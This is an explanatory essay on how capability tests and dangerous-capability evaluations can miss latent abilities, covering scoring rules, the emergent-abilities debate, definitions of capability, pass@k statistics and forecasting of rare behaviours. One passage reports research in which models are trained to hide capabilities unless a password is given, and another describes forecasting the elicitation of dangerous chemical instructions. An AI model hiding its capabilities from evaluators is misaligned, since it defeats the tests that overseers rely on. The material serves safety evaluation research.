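# Latent and Absent Capabilities in AI Models, and Which Routes to Sudden Success Can Be Detected in Advance

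## Capability tests and sudden success

A capability test gives an AI model a set of tasks and counts how many it completes. Developers and outside evaluators use these tests to decide what a model is good for and whether to release it. The count can mislead, because a model that fails every trial of a task may succeed later, after a change of prompt, some further training or the addition of a tool. The change may have revealed an ability the model already had, or it may have added one the model lacked. The difference matters most for dangerous tasks, where a developer may take no precautions because the model failed every trial.

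### Models, training and elicitation

A large language model predicts how a text continues, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its predictions depend on its weights, also called parameters, which are millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software that runs it usually samples one, meaning it picks a token at random according to those probabilities. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, points out that a network with fixed weights is in theory deterministic. The variety in its output comes mostly from deliberate settings such as "temperature", which controls how often unlikely tokens are chosen, and to a small degree from rounding in the hardware. A model therefore has a distribution of answers to a question, and a failed trial is a single sample from it.

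Training usually has two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. Post-training then adjusts the weights, using either worked examples (supervised fine-tuning) or reward (reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts and the updates favour whatever scored well). The second stage exists because predicting text is a different objective from giving people useful answers, as Zhao (2026) explains in *From Approximation to Emergence*. A base model is the model before the further training, tools or software whose effect is being tested, usually one that has only been pre-trained.

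Reward and testing both require a judgement on each answer, and with thousands of samples a program has to make it. The simplest of these programs, called checkers, compares the final answer with a stored key. Others instead run submitted code against a set of tests or verify a proof line by line. Alpay and Alakkad (2026), in *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence*, call a checker sound if every answer it accepts is correct. Many checkers return only a pass or a fail, with no partial credit for a nearly correct answer.

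Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's best performance. Testers reword the prompt, add worked examples to it, draw many samples, fine-tune the model briefly, or put it in a scaffold, which is software that gives a model tools, memory, repeated attempts or helpers. The choice of method can greatly affect whether a model succeeds. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gives examples from the models of that period. With a few worked examples in the prompt, OpenAI's GPT-3 could do four- and five-digit addition and subtraction only at its full size of 175 billion parameters. Another team fine-tuned Google's LaMDA models to write out their intermediate steps, and this began to help with eight-digit addition at 40 million parameters. The model families differ and the second team trained on the task, but these differences alone are unlikely to explain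 a gap of more than four thousand times in size. Whether a method works also depends on the model's size. Fine-tuning on written instructions made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks and helped only much larger ones, so a method that fails on one model may still work on its successor.

### What a dangerous capability evaluation is for

A dangerous capability evaluation is a capability test whose tasks represent serious misuse, such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind uses these evaluations. Analysts start with threat modelling, writing down plausible ways someone could do severe harm with a model and which capabilities that person would need from it. Evaluators then build tasks that capture those capabilities, decide on a threshold at which misuse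 could occur, and map the threshold to a measurable score. If a model scores below the threshold, the developer can argue "inability", meaning that the model cannot do the harm and so needs no safeguards against it. Forecasts of when a later model will reach the threshold determine how soon safeguards must be ready.

Shah and colleagues acknowledge one weakness, that a bad actor may try much harder than the testers did. The forecasts also assume "approximate continuity", meaning that general capabilities will not leap as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort grow gradually. That may well be true, but it gives little support to an inability argument, which is about particular tasks. General capability is an average over many tasks, and that average can rise smoothly while a model goes from never succeeding at one task to usually succeeding at it.

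### How a scoring rule produces a jump

Some of these leaps result only from how testers score the task. Suppose a model has to fill in a form with ten fields and gets each field right with probability *s*, independently of the others. Its average score will be *s* if testers give partial credit, but *s*^10 if they pass only perfect forms.

| Accuracy per field (*s*) | Share of forms with all ten fields right (*s*^10) | Chance that a test of 100 forms shows no pass |
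|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 91% |
| 0.60 | 0.6% | 55% |
| 0.70 | 2.8% | 6% |
| 0.80 | 10.7% | under 0.01% |
| 0.90 | 34.9% | practically nil |
| 0.95 | 59.9% | practically nil |
| 0.99 | 90.4% | practically nil |

The pass rate stays near zero as the model's accuracy per field rises from 0.50 to 0.70, then climbs to about a third as accuracy reaches 0.90. A small test makes this jump look even sharper. At an accuracy of 0.60, the model fills in about one form in 165 perfectly, so a test of 100 forms will more likely than not show a pass rate of zero.

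Alpay and Alakkad's general rule for *k* fields is that the more fields a pass requires, the narrower the range just below *s* = 1 in which the whole visible rise occurs. They also show that if the error per field shrinks as a power of the model's scale, with exponent α, a *k*-field test reaches a given high pass rate at about *k*^(1/α) times the scale that a one-field test needs. For ten fields and α = 0.5, that is a hundred times the scale. The formula assumes that errors are independent, but real errors often cluster (a model that misreads the form will get several fields wrong together), which lifts the pass rate above *s*^*k*. The curve usually keeps its general shape despite this.

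### The dispute over emergent abilities

This arithmetic was central to a debate in 2022 and 2023 about models that are now mainly of historical interest. Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it could not be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 scored close to zero until it reached 13 billion parameters, then improved sharply. Their most instructive case is Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. With one worked example in the prompt, GPT-3 did no better than chance at any size. Its developers suspected the architecture or the training objective and suggested a different design. Google's PaLM later beat chance without that redesign, when it was scaled up to 540 billion parameters.

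Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the reported jumps came from the metric. More than 92% of the claimed cases in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, used one of two scoring rules. Exact string match gives credit only if the whole answer is correct. The other rule gives a point only if the model assigns the right option the highest probability, so a small shift in probability can change the score from 0 to 1. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by counting wrong tokens, the curve became smooth. When they kept the strict rule but generated more test problems, even the smallest model in the family scored above chance. They also produced artificial "emergence" in image networks by choosing a suitable cut-off. They concluded only that some reported cases were products of the analysis, and did not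 rule out real emergence.

Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated the objection. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the probability of the correct text rose with scale, even among small models whose accuracy was flat. But they noted that this did not explain why accuracy jumped or show at what scale to expect the jump.

Later work found jumps that a change of metric does not remove. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models from scratch on the same data and plotted their scores against pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. On MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions, accuracy stayed at about 25%, the rate expected from guessing, until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to climb. The climb began at the same loss for models of different sizes, and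 also when the researchers plotted the probability of the correct option, a continuous measure. A second continuous measure, the Brier score (the squared error of the predicted probabilities), was already improving before that threshold. Du and colleagues answer that the Brier score can improve without the model getting better at the task. That is true, since the score also depends on how the model spreads probability over the wrong options, but this part of their case is still weaker.

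Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found another source of jumps by repeating training runs with different random seeds. On some tasks, the results fell into two clusters, runs that had acquired the ability and runs that hadn't. The probability that a run acquired the ability changed gradually with scale, but a developer who trained only one model at each size might see a sudden breakthrough, depending on the seed. The pattern also held under continuous measures.

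The metric explanation is also easy to apply too broadly. Alpay and Alakkad gave nine language models six problems that each required two correct fields. Eight of the models solved none and the ninth solved all six. Alpay and Alakkad attribute this jump to all-or-nothing scoring, but their partial-credit scores jumped too, from at most 1 point out of 6 among the eight to 6 for the ninth. The nine models also came from five different laboratories, so there was no reason to expect scores to rise smoothly from one model to the next.

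In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) conclude that the choice of metric explains some reported cases of sudden success but not others, and that it is still unclear which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change of mechanism inside the model. The choice of metric and a change of mechanism can both contribute to the same jump. A model may gradually acquire several prerequisites and then combine them into something new, as Zhao notes, while the benchmark records only the final success.

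### When a smooth metric helps

Schaeffer and colleagues recommended forecasting with continuous metrics, or else collecting enough test data to detect very small success rates. This is good advice only if the eventual success depends on the smooth quantity being measured.

Suppose that, on the earlier form with ten fields, the model gets nine fields right 99% of the time and the tenth never. Its average accuracy per field is 0.89, from which the formula predicts a pass rate of 32%. The true rate is zero, and will stay zero however much the model improves on the nine easy fields, so the useful measure is accuracy on the tenth field. Similarly, accuracy per digit is worth tracking in long addition if the model will work unaided, but is almost irrelevant if it is about to be given a calculator. The probability that a model assigns to a reference solution has the same limitation, since the model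 may end up solving the problem by a completely different method.

Choosing a smooth metric therefore means guessing in advance how the success will come about, which is much easier to work out afterwards. Barez and colleagues describe "progress measures", quantities inside a network that rise gradually before its behaviour changes abruptly in training. Researchers typically derive these from the finished mechanism and then measure them in earlier saved copies of the model. Very few have used one to predict a change that had not yet happened.

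### Six routes to success

A route is a way in which a task that always failed comes to succeed. There are six to consider:

1. A rare success becomes common: the model was already producing complete correct answers, too seldom for an ordinary number of trials to show one, and their share then rises.
2. Step reliability rises: the model makes fewer errors at each step of a long task, until whole attempts start to come through without a mistake.
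3. Hidden knowledge is unlocked: the weights already hold the necessary information, and a different prompt or a little fine-tuning brings it into the output.
4. Known skills are newly combined: the model could already carry out every step when told which one to do, and it now chooses, orders and joins the steps itself.
5. Training adds a skill: new data or new rewards put into the weights an ability that no reasonable elicitation would have found there before.
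6. Outside resources are added: the weights stay as they are, and a tool, a document, a scaffold or another model supplies what was missing.

One success can involve several of these routes. A coding model may start to pass a task after a round of reinforcement learning and a move to a better scaffold. Between one test and the next, its developers may have made its steps more reliable, taught it something new and given it a missing tool. The pass rate alone is not enough to separate the effects of these changes.

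## What it means for a capability to be latent or absent

Evaluators need a definition of capability before they can say whether a change revealed an ability or added one. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, borrow one from philosophers' work on human abilities. Roughly, a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". This is a good start, but it doesn't limit how much help the model may get, and without a limit even an untrained network would have almost any skill.

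### What counts as trying

Harding and Sharadin use "the model" to mean only the function that turns a list of tokens into a score for each possible next token. They treat the prompt, sampling settings and surrounding software as background conditions, like the lighting in an eye test. On the simplest definition, a model can do a task if it reliably gets the task's questions right under at least one set of background conditions.

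That already covers a model that fails only because it wasn't given the right prompt. A base model that receives a bare arithmetic question may continue with more questions, as if the text were a worksheet. If two solved examples come before the question, it may answer correctly. The weights are the same in both cases, so the model already had the ability, but the first prompt did not bring it out.

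Coincidentally correct answers are a harder problem. In one of Harding and Sharadin's examples, a user tells a chatbot to output 57 whatever the question, then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The answer is right, but it isn't evidence that the model can add. Harding and Sharadin therefore also require that there be background conditions under which, reliably across questions, the model succeeds whenever the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at the task. They call this "trying", but they mean only that the output is best explained this way, not that the model has will or awareness.

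Their behavioural test for it has two parts. The output should change when the question changes in a way that matters to the task, and stay the same when only the wording changes. If the tester replaces 23 with 24, a model that is adding will answer 58, while a model obeying the instruction will still answer 57. A model told to name a random number between 50 and 60 fails the second part, because its answer varies even when the sum does not. Evaluators already use tests like this. BERT, an early Google language model, scored well on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Its performance fell when researchers wrote examples on which simple shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shares enough words with the premises, gave the wrong answer.

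To evaluate a model on this definition, testers put many questions to it under several sets of background conditions, discard the outputs that were not attempts, and count successes among the rest. A refusal is therefore not evidence of inability. On Harding and Sharadin's account, training a chatbot on human preferences makes it attempt harmful tasks less often, but mostly doesn't change its chance of success when it does attempt one. The definition is harder to defend if that training works so well that no prompt ever produces an attempt. It may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but most people would say it had lost the ability. Harding and Sharadin suggest also requiring that the relevant action be "practically available" to the model, which they measure by how probable the action is. Applying the definition then still requires a judgement about how small a probability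 counts.

### The objection that everything is latent

If any nonzero chance of success counted as a capability, every language model would be capable of any task that can be done in text. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) count a problem as within a model's reach if any of *k* sampled answers is correct. They acknowledge that with an astronomically large *k*, even picking tokens uniformly at random would produce the correct reasoning. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a correct answer 20 tokens long, this would succeed about once in 10^94 attempts. Yue and colleagues reply to this objection that their base models already produced correct answers with *k* at 128 or 1,024, which are practical numbers of samples.

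The objection also depends on a software setting. Many samplers, including the one Yue and colleagues used in their tests, drop the least likely tokens at each step, which gives some answers a probability of exactly zero. It would be odd if changing that setting made a model gain or lose a capability.

Harding and Sharadin can easily dismiss random typing, since it is neither reliable nor sensitive to the question, but training is harder to dismiss. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) left the inner layers of small two-layer transformers (the type of network behind most language models) at their random starting values. They trained only the embeddings, the tables that convert input tokens into vectors and output vectors back into tokens. At a width of 1,024, these networks scored 100% on four tasks: addition with a fixed modulus, finding an item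 in a long list, ten-digit addition, and deciding whether a string of parentheses balances. Zhong and Andreas conclude that some algorithmic capabilities are present in a transformer before any training and need only a suitable encoding of the inputs and outputs.

Even prompting can do this in theory. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, 2026) proves that a single-layer attention network with random weights can approximate any function in a broad class of continuous functions, given the right soft prompt, which is a list of numerical vectors that goes into the network alongside the input and need not correspond to any words. The same prompt works for every input to the function. A tester who applied the test for trying would probably have to say that the random network can compute the function.

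### Counting what comes from outside

Hsu and Lai's proof suggests a reply, because the information about the target function comes from whoever writes the prompt. They build the prompt from *n* vectors, each encoding a sample input and the function's value there. The prompt is therefore a table of answers, and the network interpolates between them by taking an average that gives more weight to points near the question. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the squared error shrinks as *n*^(−2α/(2α+*d*)), where *d* is the number of dimensions in which the inputs really vary and α measures the function's smoothness. With α = 1, cutting the squared error to a quarter takes 8 times as many points in one dimension and 4,096 times as many in ten.

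A definition of "latent" should therefore limit the information that the tester supplies. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) instead distinguishes by method, calling a capability latent if prompting or steering (adjusting the model's internal states as it runs) can elicit it, and absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. That is convenient, but ten worked examples carry the same information in a prompt as in fine-tuning data, and Hsu and Lai show that a prompt can hold an entire function. Harding and Sharadin likewise regard the difference between tuning an existing model and training a new one as a matter of degree. They suggest the amount of fine-tuning needed as a rough measure of how hard a capability is to elicit.

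Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, give a way of counting. They define the complexity of a task *T* at performance δ, written *C*(*T*_δ), as the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches that performance. If the program may also use a model with weights θ, the length becomes *C*(*T*_δ | θ). The information that the model holds about the task is the difference:

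*I*(*T*_δ; θ) = *C*(*T*_δ) − *C*(*T*_δ | θ)

A model is (*b*, δ)-adaptable to a task if a program of at most *b* bits brings it to performance δ. The program can contain a prompt, a compressed set of training examples or a set of weight changes, so all three can be measured in bits.

By this measure, Zhong and Andreas's random networks look much less capable. A few lines of ordinary code can balance parentheses without a network, so *C*(*T*_δ) is tiny and the random weights can hardly reduce it. The same is true of their other three tasks. No short program can generate arbitrary facts, and when the networks had to memorise such facts, the random one memorised only 5% of them, compared with 80% for a fully trained one. When trained on simple stories, the random networks produced text that was grammatical but mostly nonsense.

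Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared random and pre-trained versions of Olmo3-7B, an open language model, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Their best score was 1.1% with the random weights and 67.6% with the pre-trained ones. The larger Olmo3-32B solved under 30% of the problems with a bare prompt, but 72.2% with a program of only 4,358 bits. That is about 545 bytes, the length of a short paragraph, which is too little to hold school mathematics, so most of the ability must have come from the weights.

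The measure has two loopholes. Vergara-Browne and colleagues treat Python's libraries as part of the machine, so if a program uses a library to do the mathematics, only the call to the library adds to its length. They also count the length of the final program but not the work of finding it, and even a short prompt may take an enormous search to find. A budget therefore has to cover effort as well as information, by specifying how many prompts a tester may try, how many samples they may draw, how many examples and how much computing power they may use in fine-tuning, and which tools are allowed.

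A capability is latent if some elicitation within a stated budget brings it out of the existing weights while adding little information about the task. It is absent if no elicitation within that budget brings it out, so that something must be added. For either term to mean much, the tester must also state the range of questions and the required success rate.

### How probable success has to be

To study reinforcement learning, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) propose two cut-offs for that rate in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* and apply them to each problem separately. A problem is in the model's "null set" if the probability of a correct answer is below ε, about 0.023, and in its "feasible set" if the probability is at least δ, which they set at 0.125. Problems in between are "transitional".

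The lower figure comes from the rule of three. If *K* independent attempts all fail, the 95% upper limit on the success probability is about 3/*K*, and Wang and colleagues use *K* = 128. The upper figure is 1/8, the probability at which eight attempts yield one correct answer on average. The table shows how often a model would solve a problem at least once, assuming its attempts are independent.

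| Success probability per attempt | Class | At least one success in 8 attempts | At least one success in 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | Null | 0.8% | 12% |
| 0.010 | Null | 8% | 72% |
| 0.023 | Boundary of null and transitional | 17% | 95% |
| 0.050 | Transitional | 34% | 99.9% |
| 0.125 | Feasible | 66% | practically certain |

Wang and colleagues' descriptions of the null set and of feasible problems are both too strong. They describe success in the null set as effectively a zero-probability event, but the set includes problems with a success probability of 0.01 per attempt, which a model would usually solve at least once in 128 attempts. They describe feasible problems as reliably solvable within the budget, but at a probability of 0.125 a model fails all eight attempts about a third of the time. A 95% chance of success in eight attempts requires a probability of about 0.31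 per attempt.

The three-way division is still useful because it covers capabilities that are neither clearly present nor clearly missing. The cut-offs should depend on how someone would use the model. An attacker who can make 10,000 attempts and check each one can exploit a success probability of 0.0003, but someone with a single attempt needs a probability close to 1. The same model can also be in the null set with one prompt and in the feasible set with another, so a test for latency should use the highest success probability achievable within the elicitation budget.

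### Hard cases

If the prompt contains the answer, a correct output shows only that the model can copy. The test for trying detects the instruction to output 57, but it could miss a subtler case. Suppose a program adds the two numbers and tells the model to output the total. The output then changes with the question and not with the wording, so the model passes the test without doing any addition. A tester could detect this by making the program give the model a wrong total, or by noticing that the program already does the whole task. The length of the help is also evidence. A table of answers to every sum of two two-digit numbers needs 8,100 entries and grows with the range of questions, while a prompt that elicits real addition stays the same length.

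**A hint of a few words suffices.** If the same hint, such as an instruction to write out the steps, works for every problem, the ability was latent. But if someone chose the hint for one particular problem, that person may have done the hard part. Choosing one of 1,000 methods takes only about 10 bits, but the model may be unable to make that choice. If the model can list the methods itself and a checker is available, it can try all 1,000, so the hint saves it at most 1,000 attempts. If it would never have thought of the method, the tester has shown only that it can carry out the method when told to.

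**If ten training examples are enough** to bring out an ability, the ability was usually latent. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, explain that a model may have several plausible interpretations of a task. Asked "What is 2 + 2?", it might answer "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2", and one example is enough to show which kind of answer the tester wants. But ten examples could also teach a small skill outright, such as a made-up code with ten entries, so whether they indicate a latent ability depends on the size of the skill. Translation is a clearer case of a latent ability. Vergara-Browne and colleagues raised Olmo3-7B's English-to-French score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with reference translations, using a program of 3,992 bits, which is far too short to contain a French dictionary.

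If a model needs a million training examples to show an ability, the ability counts as absent under most training budgets. But the number of examples can overstate how much the model lacked, because many may be redundant and the training method may be inefficient. Excess description length, proposed by Donoway and colleagues, is an attempt to measure how much the model learned from the examples. They score each correct answer just before the model first trains on it, as −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the probability the model gave that answer. They then add up the scores and subtract the total the finished model would get on the same number of new examples. If the scores for 100 training answers add up to 150 bits and the finished model averages 1 bit per new answer, the excess is 50 bits. If the answers are random, the excess is about zero however long training lasts, because they contain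 no pattern that generalises to new examples. The result depends on the training method, and the theory currently covers only supervised fine-tuning.

**The model recognises the right answer but never writes it.** Recognising an answer and producing it are separate capabilities, and the model clearly has only the first. In a four-option test, the tester supplies the candidates and the model's choice adds at most two bits of information. Recognition can be used to produce the answer if something generates a short enough list of candidates for the model to judge. That works for a four-digit code, which has 10,000 possibilities, but not for a page-long proof. Production is latent if a better prompt or a little fine-tuning makes the model write the answer itself. Finding the answer in the model's internal states with a probe is evidence that production is latent, but not proof.

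### A difference of degree

None of these cases reveals a natural boundary between latent and absent capabilities. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between the pre-trained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and that training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. The share recovered followed a smooth S-shaped curve as the number of trained parameters grew, with no point at which eliciting an ability stopped and teaching it began. The parameter count is also a poor test by itself. In one of Zhong and Andreas's variants, a random network learned to balance parentheses perfectly with about 8,000 trained parameters, well within the range that recovered 95%.

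Vergara-Browne and colleagues found no principled way to choose a single threshold either. They report that programs slightly longer than 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes, brought all their models to their best scores on a test of following instructions. They take this as evidence that the abilities were mostly there already, since pre-training had used terabytes of data. But a million training examples that each contributed 10 bits would also total 10 million bits, so whether that is a little or a lot depends on the comparison.

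Even so, the two ends of the scale are far apart. *Bits That Count*, which applies excess description length to real models, finds that eliciting an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level, and that a few bits from a single example are often enough to reach much of a model's best performance. Donoway and colleagues also report that in elicitation the information absorbed per example falls steadily as the training set grows, while in teaching it can rise at first as the parts of a new skill accumulate. When they taught a model the underlying skill beforehand, a task that had looked like teaching began to look like elicitation, and the information needed fell by a factor of 10 to 100. The distinction is therefore one of degree, but many real cases are probably far from the middle.

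### Undetectable, or only too costly to detect

Donoway and colleagues point out that a latent capability and an absent one can produce identical scores before fine-tuning, though a longer search or a different method may distinguish them. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) train models to hide capabilities unless the prompt contains a password. A password of six random words from a list of 50,000 contains about 94 bits, fewer than many short sentences, and no information about the task. Guessing it could take 10^28 prompts, but the capability is still in the weights, and fine-tuning might bring it out without the password. Hofstätter and colleagues note that latent capabilities have also been found in ordinary models, sometimes long after release.

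If a task depends on a code that somebody will generate next week, the code is not in the model's weights, and sampling, fine-tuning or inspection cannot reveal it except by a lucky guess. A tester can supply a stand-in to check whether the model would use such a code correctly, but cannot learn from the base model whether the model will ever receive the real code.

Absence is also hard to prove because, as Vergara-Browne and colleagues show, their measure of complexity is uncomputable, meaning that no general procedure can find the shortest program for every task. Each program they find puts an upper limit on the information needed, but a shorter one may exist. A failed elicitation therefore cannot prove that a capability is absent, although a successful one can prove that it is latent. Limiting the length of prompts removes the theoretical obstacle, since a tester could in principle run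 the model on every prompt of, say, 20 tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10^94 such prompts, so in practice a finding of absence rests on testing a tiny fraction of them.

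## Rare successes and what repeated sampling can find

In the simplest of the six routes, a rare success becomes common because people run the model far more often, or because a new prompt or further training raises the chance of success on each attempt. The direct test is to draw many samples from the base model, and elementary probability gives how many are needed.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

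Suppose a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. It fails *k* times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one success is

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

When *kp* is well below 1, this probability is roughly *kp*, so doubling the attempts nearly doubles it. A dataset's pass@*k* is the average of this probability over all its problems.

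*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) includes three programming problems that OpenAI's early coding model Codex solved with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The table shows the formula's result for each probability.

| Attempts (*k*) | *p* = 0.9 | *p* = 0.17 | *p* = 0.005 | Average of the three | Formula applied to the average *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
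| 1 | 90% | 17% | 0.5% | 36% | 36% |
| 10 | practically 100% | 84% | 5% | 63% | 99% |
| 100 | practically 100% | practically 100% | 39% | 80% | practically 100% |
| 1,000 | practically 100% | practically 100% | 99% | 99.8% | practically 100% |

The last column is wrong because the average *p* of 0.36 doesn't show that one problem is very hard. In a more extreme example, a model scores 10% with one attempt per problem on each of two datasets. Every problem in the first dataset has *p* = 0.1, while in the second a tenth of the problems have *p* = 1 and the rest have *p* = 0. With 50 attempts per problem, the model solves 99.5% of the first dataset and still only 10% of the second. To predict the score with more attempts, a developer therefore needs the success count for each problem.

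To estimate pass@*k*, a tester could draw *k* samples per problem and record whether any passed, but the result would be noisy. Chen, Tworek and colleagues instead draw a larger number *n* (200 in their tests), count the correct ones, *c*, and calculate

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. This is the share of all possible groups of *k* samples that contain at least one correct answer. With 10 samples, 2 of them correct, there are 252 groups of five, and 56 contain only failures, so the estimate of pass@5 is 78%. Putting the observed rate of 0.2 into the simple formula gives 67%, and that shortcut is too low on average. *n* must be at least *k*, and the samples must be separate draws from the model. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises evaluations that break this condition by counting the test cases run on a single program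 as if they were separate attempts.

### When every trial fails

If *c* is zero, the estimate is zero for every *k* up to *n*. That doesn't mean the task is impossible for the model. What *n* failures do provide is an upper limit on *p*, which comes from asking how large *p* could be before such a run of failures became surprising. Setting the probability of *n* failures to 5% gives

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*

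If a model fails all of n independent attempts at a task, the 95% upper limit on its success rate is about 3/n. This is the rule of three, which Wang and colleagues used to set the boundary of their null set. The limit is about 3% after 100 failures and about 0.3% after 1,000. The true rate may be anywhere below the limit, including exactly zero, so the rule cannot distinguish a rare ability from an absent one.

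Suppose the true probability of success per trial, *p*, is 0.001. A test of 100 trials will show no successes 90% of the time, and one of 1,000 trials will show none 37% of the time. A tester needs 2,995 trials for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. If users then make a million attempts, they will get about 1,000 successes.

A developer who wants to rule such successes out needs even more trials. Showing with 95% confidence that a million attempts would yield no more than one success on average takes about three million trials, all of them failures. Showing with the same confidence that the chance of even one success in a million attempts is below 5% takes about 58 million. Pooling different tasks doesn't remove this requirement. A thousand failures spread evenly over ten tasks limit the average *p* to about 0.3%, but each task has had only 100 trials, so any one of them could have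 a *p* of nearly 3%.

### Estimating rates too small to observe

*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed PassUntil, an early attempt to measure such rates. The tester keeps sampling until the model has succeeded a set number of times, rather than stopping after a fixed number of samples. If the first success comes on the 20,000th sample, the estimated rate is 0.00005, whereas a test of 100 samples would almost certainly have recorded zero. Hu and colleagues used rates measured on small models to predict a larger model's coding score before training it. For a success rate of *p*, the method needs about 1/*p* samples for each success, and it never finishes if *p* is zero.

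A tester can calculate the probability of one particular answer without sampling, by multiplying the model's probabilities for the answer's tokens. This works however small the probability is. It usually underestimates the model's chance of success, since many other wordings would also be correct.

A third approach extrapolates from easy problems to hard ones. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) assume that the values of *p* across a dataset follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two shape parameters, α and β. They fit α and β to the number of successes on each problem, then calculate the average pass@*k* for a *k* much larger than they sampled. They spend each further attempt on the problem with the fewest successes so far, because pass@*k* at large *k* depends on the hard problems.

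*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) derives how the share of unsolved problems falls with the number of attempts per problem, *k*. The chance of failing every attempt at a single problem shrinks exponentially with *k*. But if success rates across problems follow a beta distribution, the unsolved share of the dataset shrinks only as *k*^(−α), because the hardest problems take many more attempts to solve. With α = 0.5, a hundred times as many attempts leave a tenth as many problems unsolved.

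Kazdan and colleagues checked their forecasts against 10,000 real samples per problem on mathematics, competitive programming and harmful requests. Their forecasts were more accurate than those of the usual method, which fits a straight line to log pass@*k* against log *k* and sometimes predicted success rates above 100%. With only 10,000 samples per problem, they could not measure any *p* below about 0.0001.

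A more basic difficulty is that Kazdan and colleagues assume every *p* is greater than zero, and a beta distribution cannot put a share of the problems at exactly zero. The fitted curve therefore always approaches 100% as *k* grows. It may forecast well when the unsolved problems are merely hard, but it cannot provide evidence that the ability to solve them is latent rather than absent, because the method assumes that every problem is solvable.

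### Forecasting from a few hundred queries to many thousands

A deployed model also receives a much wider range of prompts than any test contains, and some of them may be much more likely to elicit a given behaviour than the test prompts are. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict how well the most effective prompts will work. They define a prompt's elicitation probability as the probability that one sampled output shows the behaviour, such as giving useful instructions for making a dangerous chemical. They measure this probability for each prompt in a small evaluation set and then extrapolate from the highest values.

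The extrapolation uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*). For a broad class of distributions, the score that only one query in *n* exceeds rises roughly linearly with log *n*. They fit that line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation and extend it to larger *n*.

Suppose the best query in a typical ten has an elicitation probability of 10^−12, and the best in a hundred has 10^−6. The tenfold increase in queries has halved the exponent. If each further tenfold increase halves it again, the best query in 1,000 will have a probability of 0.001, the best in 10,000 about 0.03 and the best in 100,000 about 0.18. Sampling one answer to each of the first hundred queries would almost certainly not have elicited the behavior.

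In their main tests, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 chemical and biological substances and put them to Anthropic's Claude models of 2024. They used samples of 900 queries to forecast the success probability of the most effective query among 90,000, and 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings, the average error was about a factor of 50, and 34% of the forecasts were too low. A simpler method, which fitted a log-normal curve to all the sampled queries rather than just the top ten, was too low 72% of the time. They also found that the overall risk can be high even when no single query is effective. If 500,000 queries each have a 0.00001 probability of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is more than 99%.

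These forecasts cover up to three orders of magnitude more queries than the evaluation, for instance 90,000 queries from an evaluation of 100. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries but have not tested it there. It requires the evaluation queries to come from the same distribution as the deployed ones. Attackers who adapt to the model's answers will violate this requirement. The method also requires fixed weights, so it applies to wider use of the same model but not to its successor.

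### The coverage principle

A model's pre-training loss takes little compute to measure, but it is not a reliable substitute for repeated sampling, because it is an average and the usefulness of repeated sampling depends on the probability of particular good answers. For example, suppose two models face 100 problems with one correct answer each. Model A gives every correct answer a probability of 0.01. Model B gives 72 of them a probability of 0.5 and the other 28 a probability of one in a million. B has the lower average loss on the correct answers (4.37 against 4.61), and with one sample per problem it solves 36 problems on average, while A solves one. With 1,000 samples per problem, A solves practically all 100, while B still solves only about 72.

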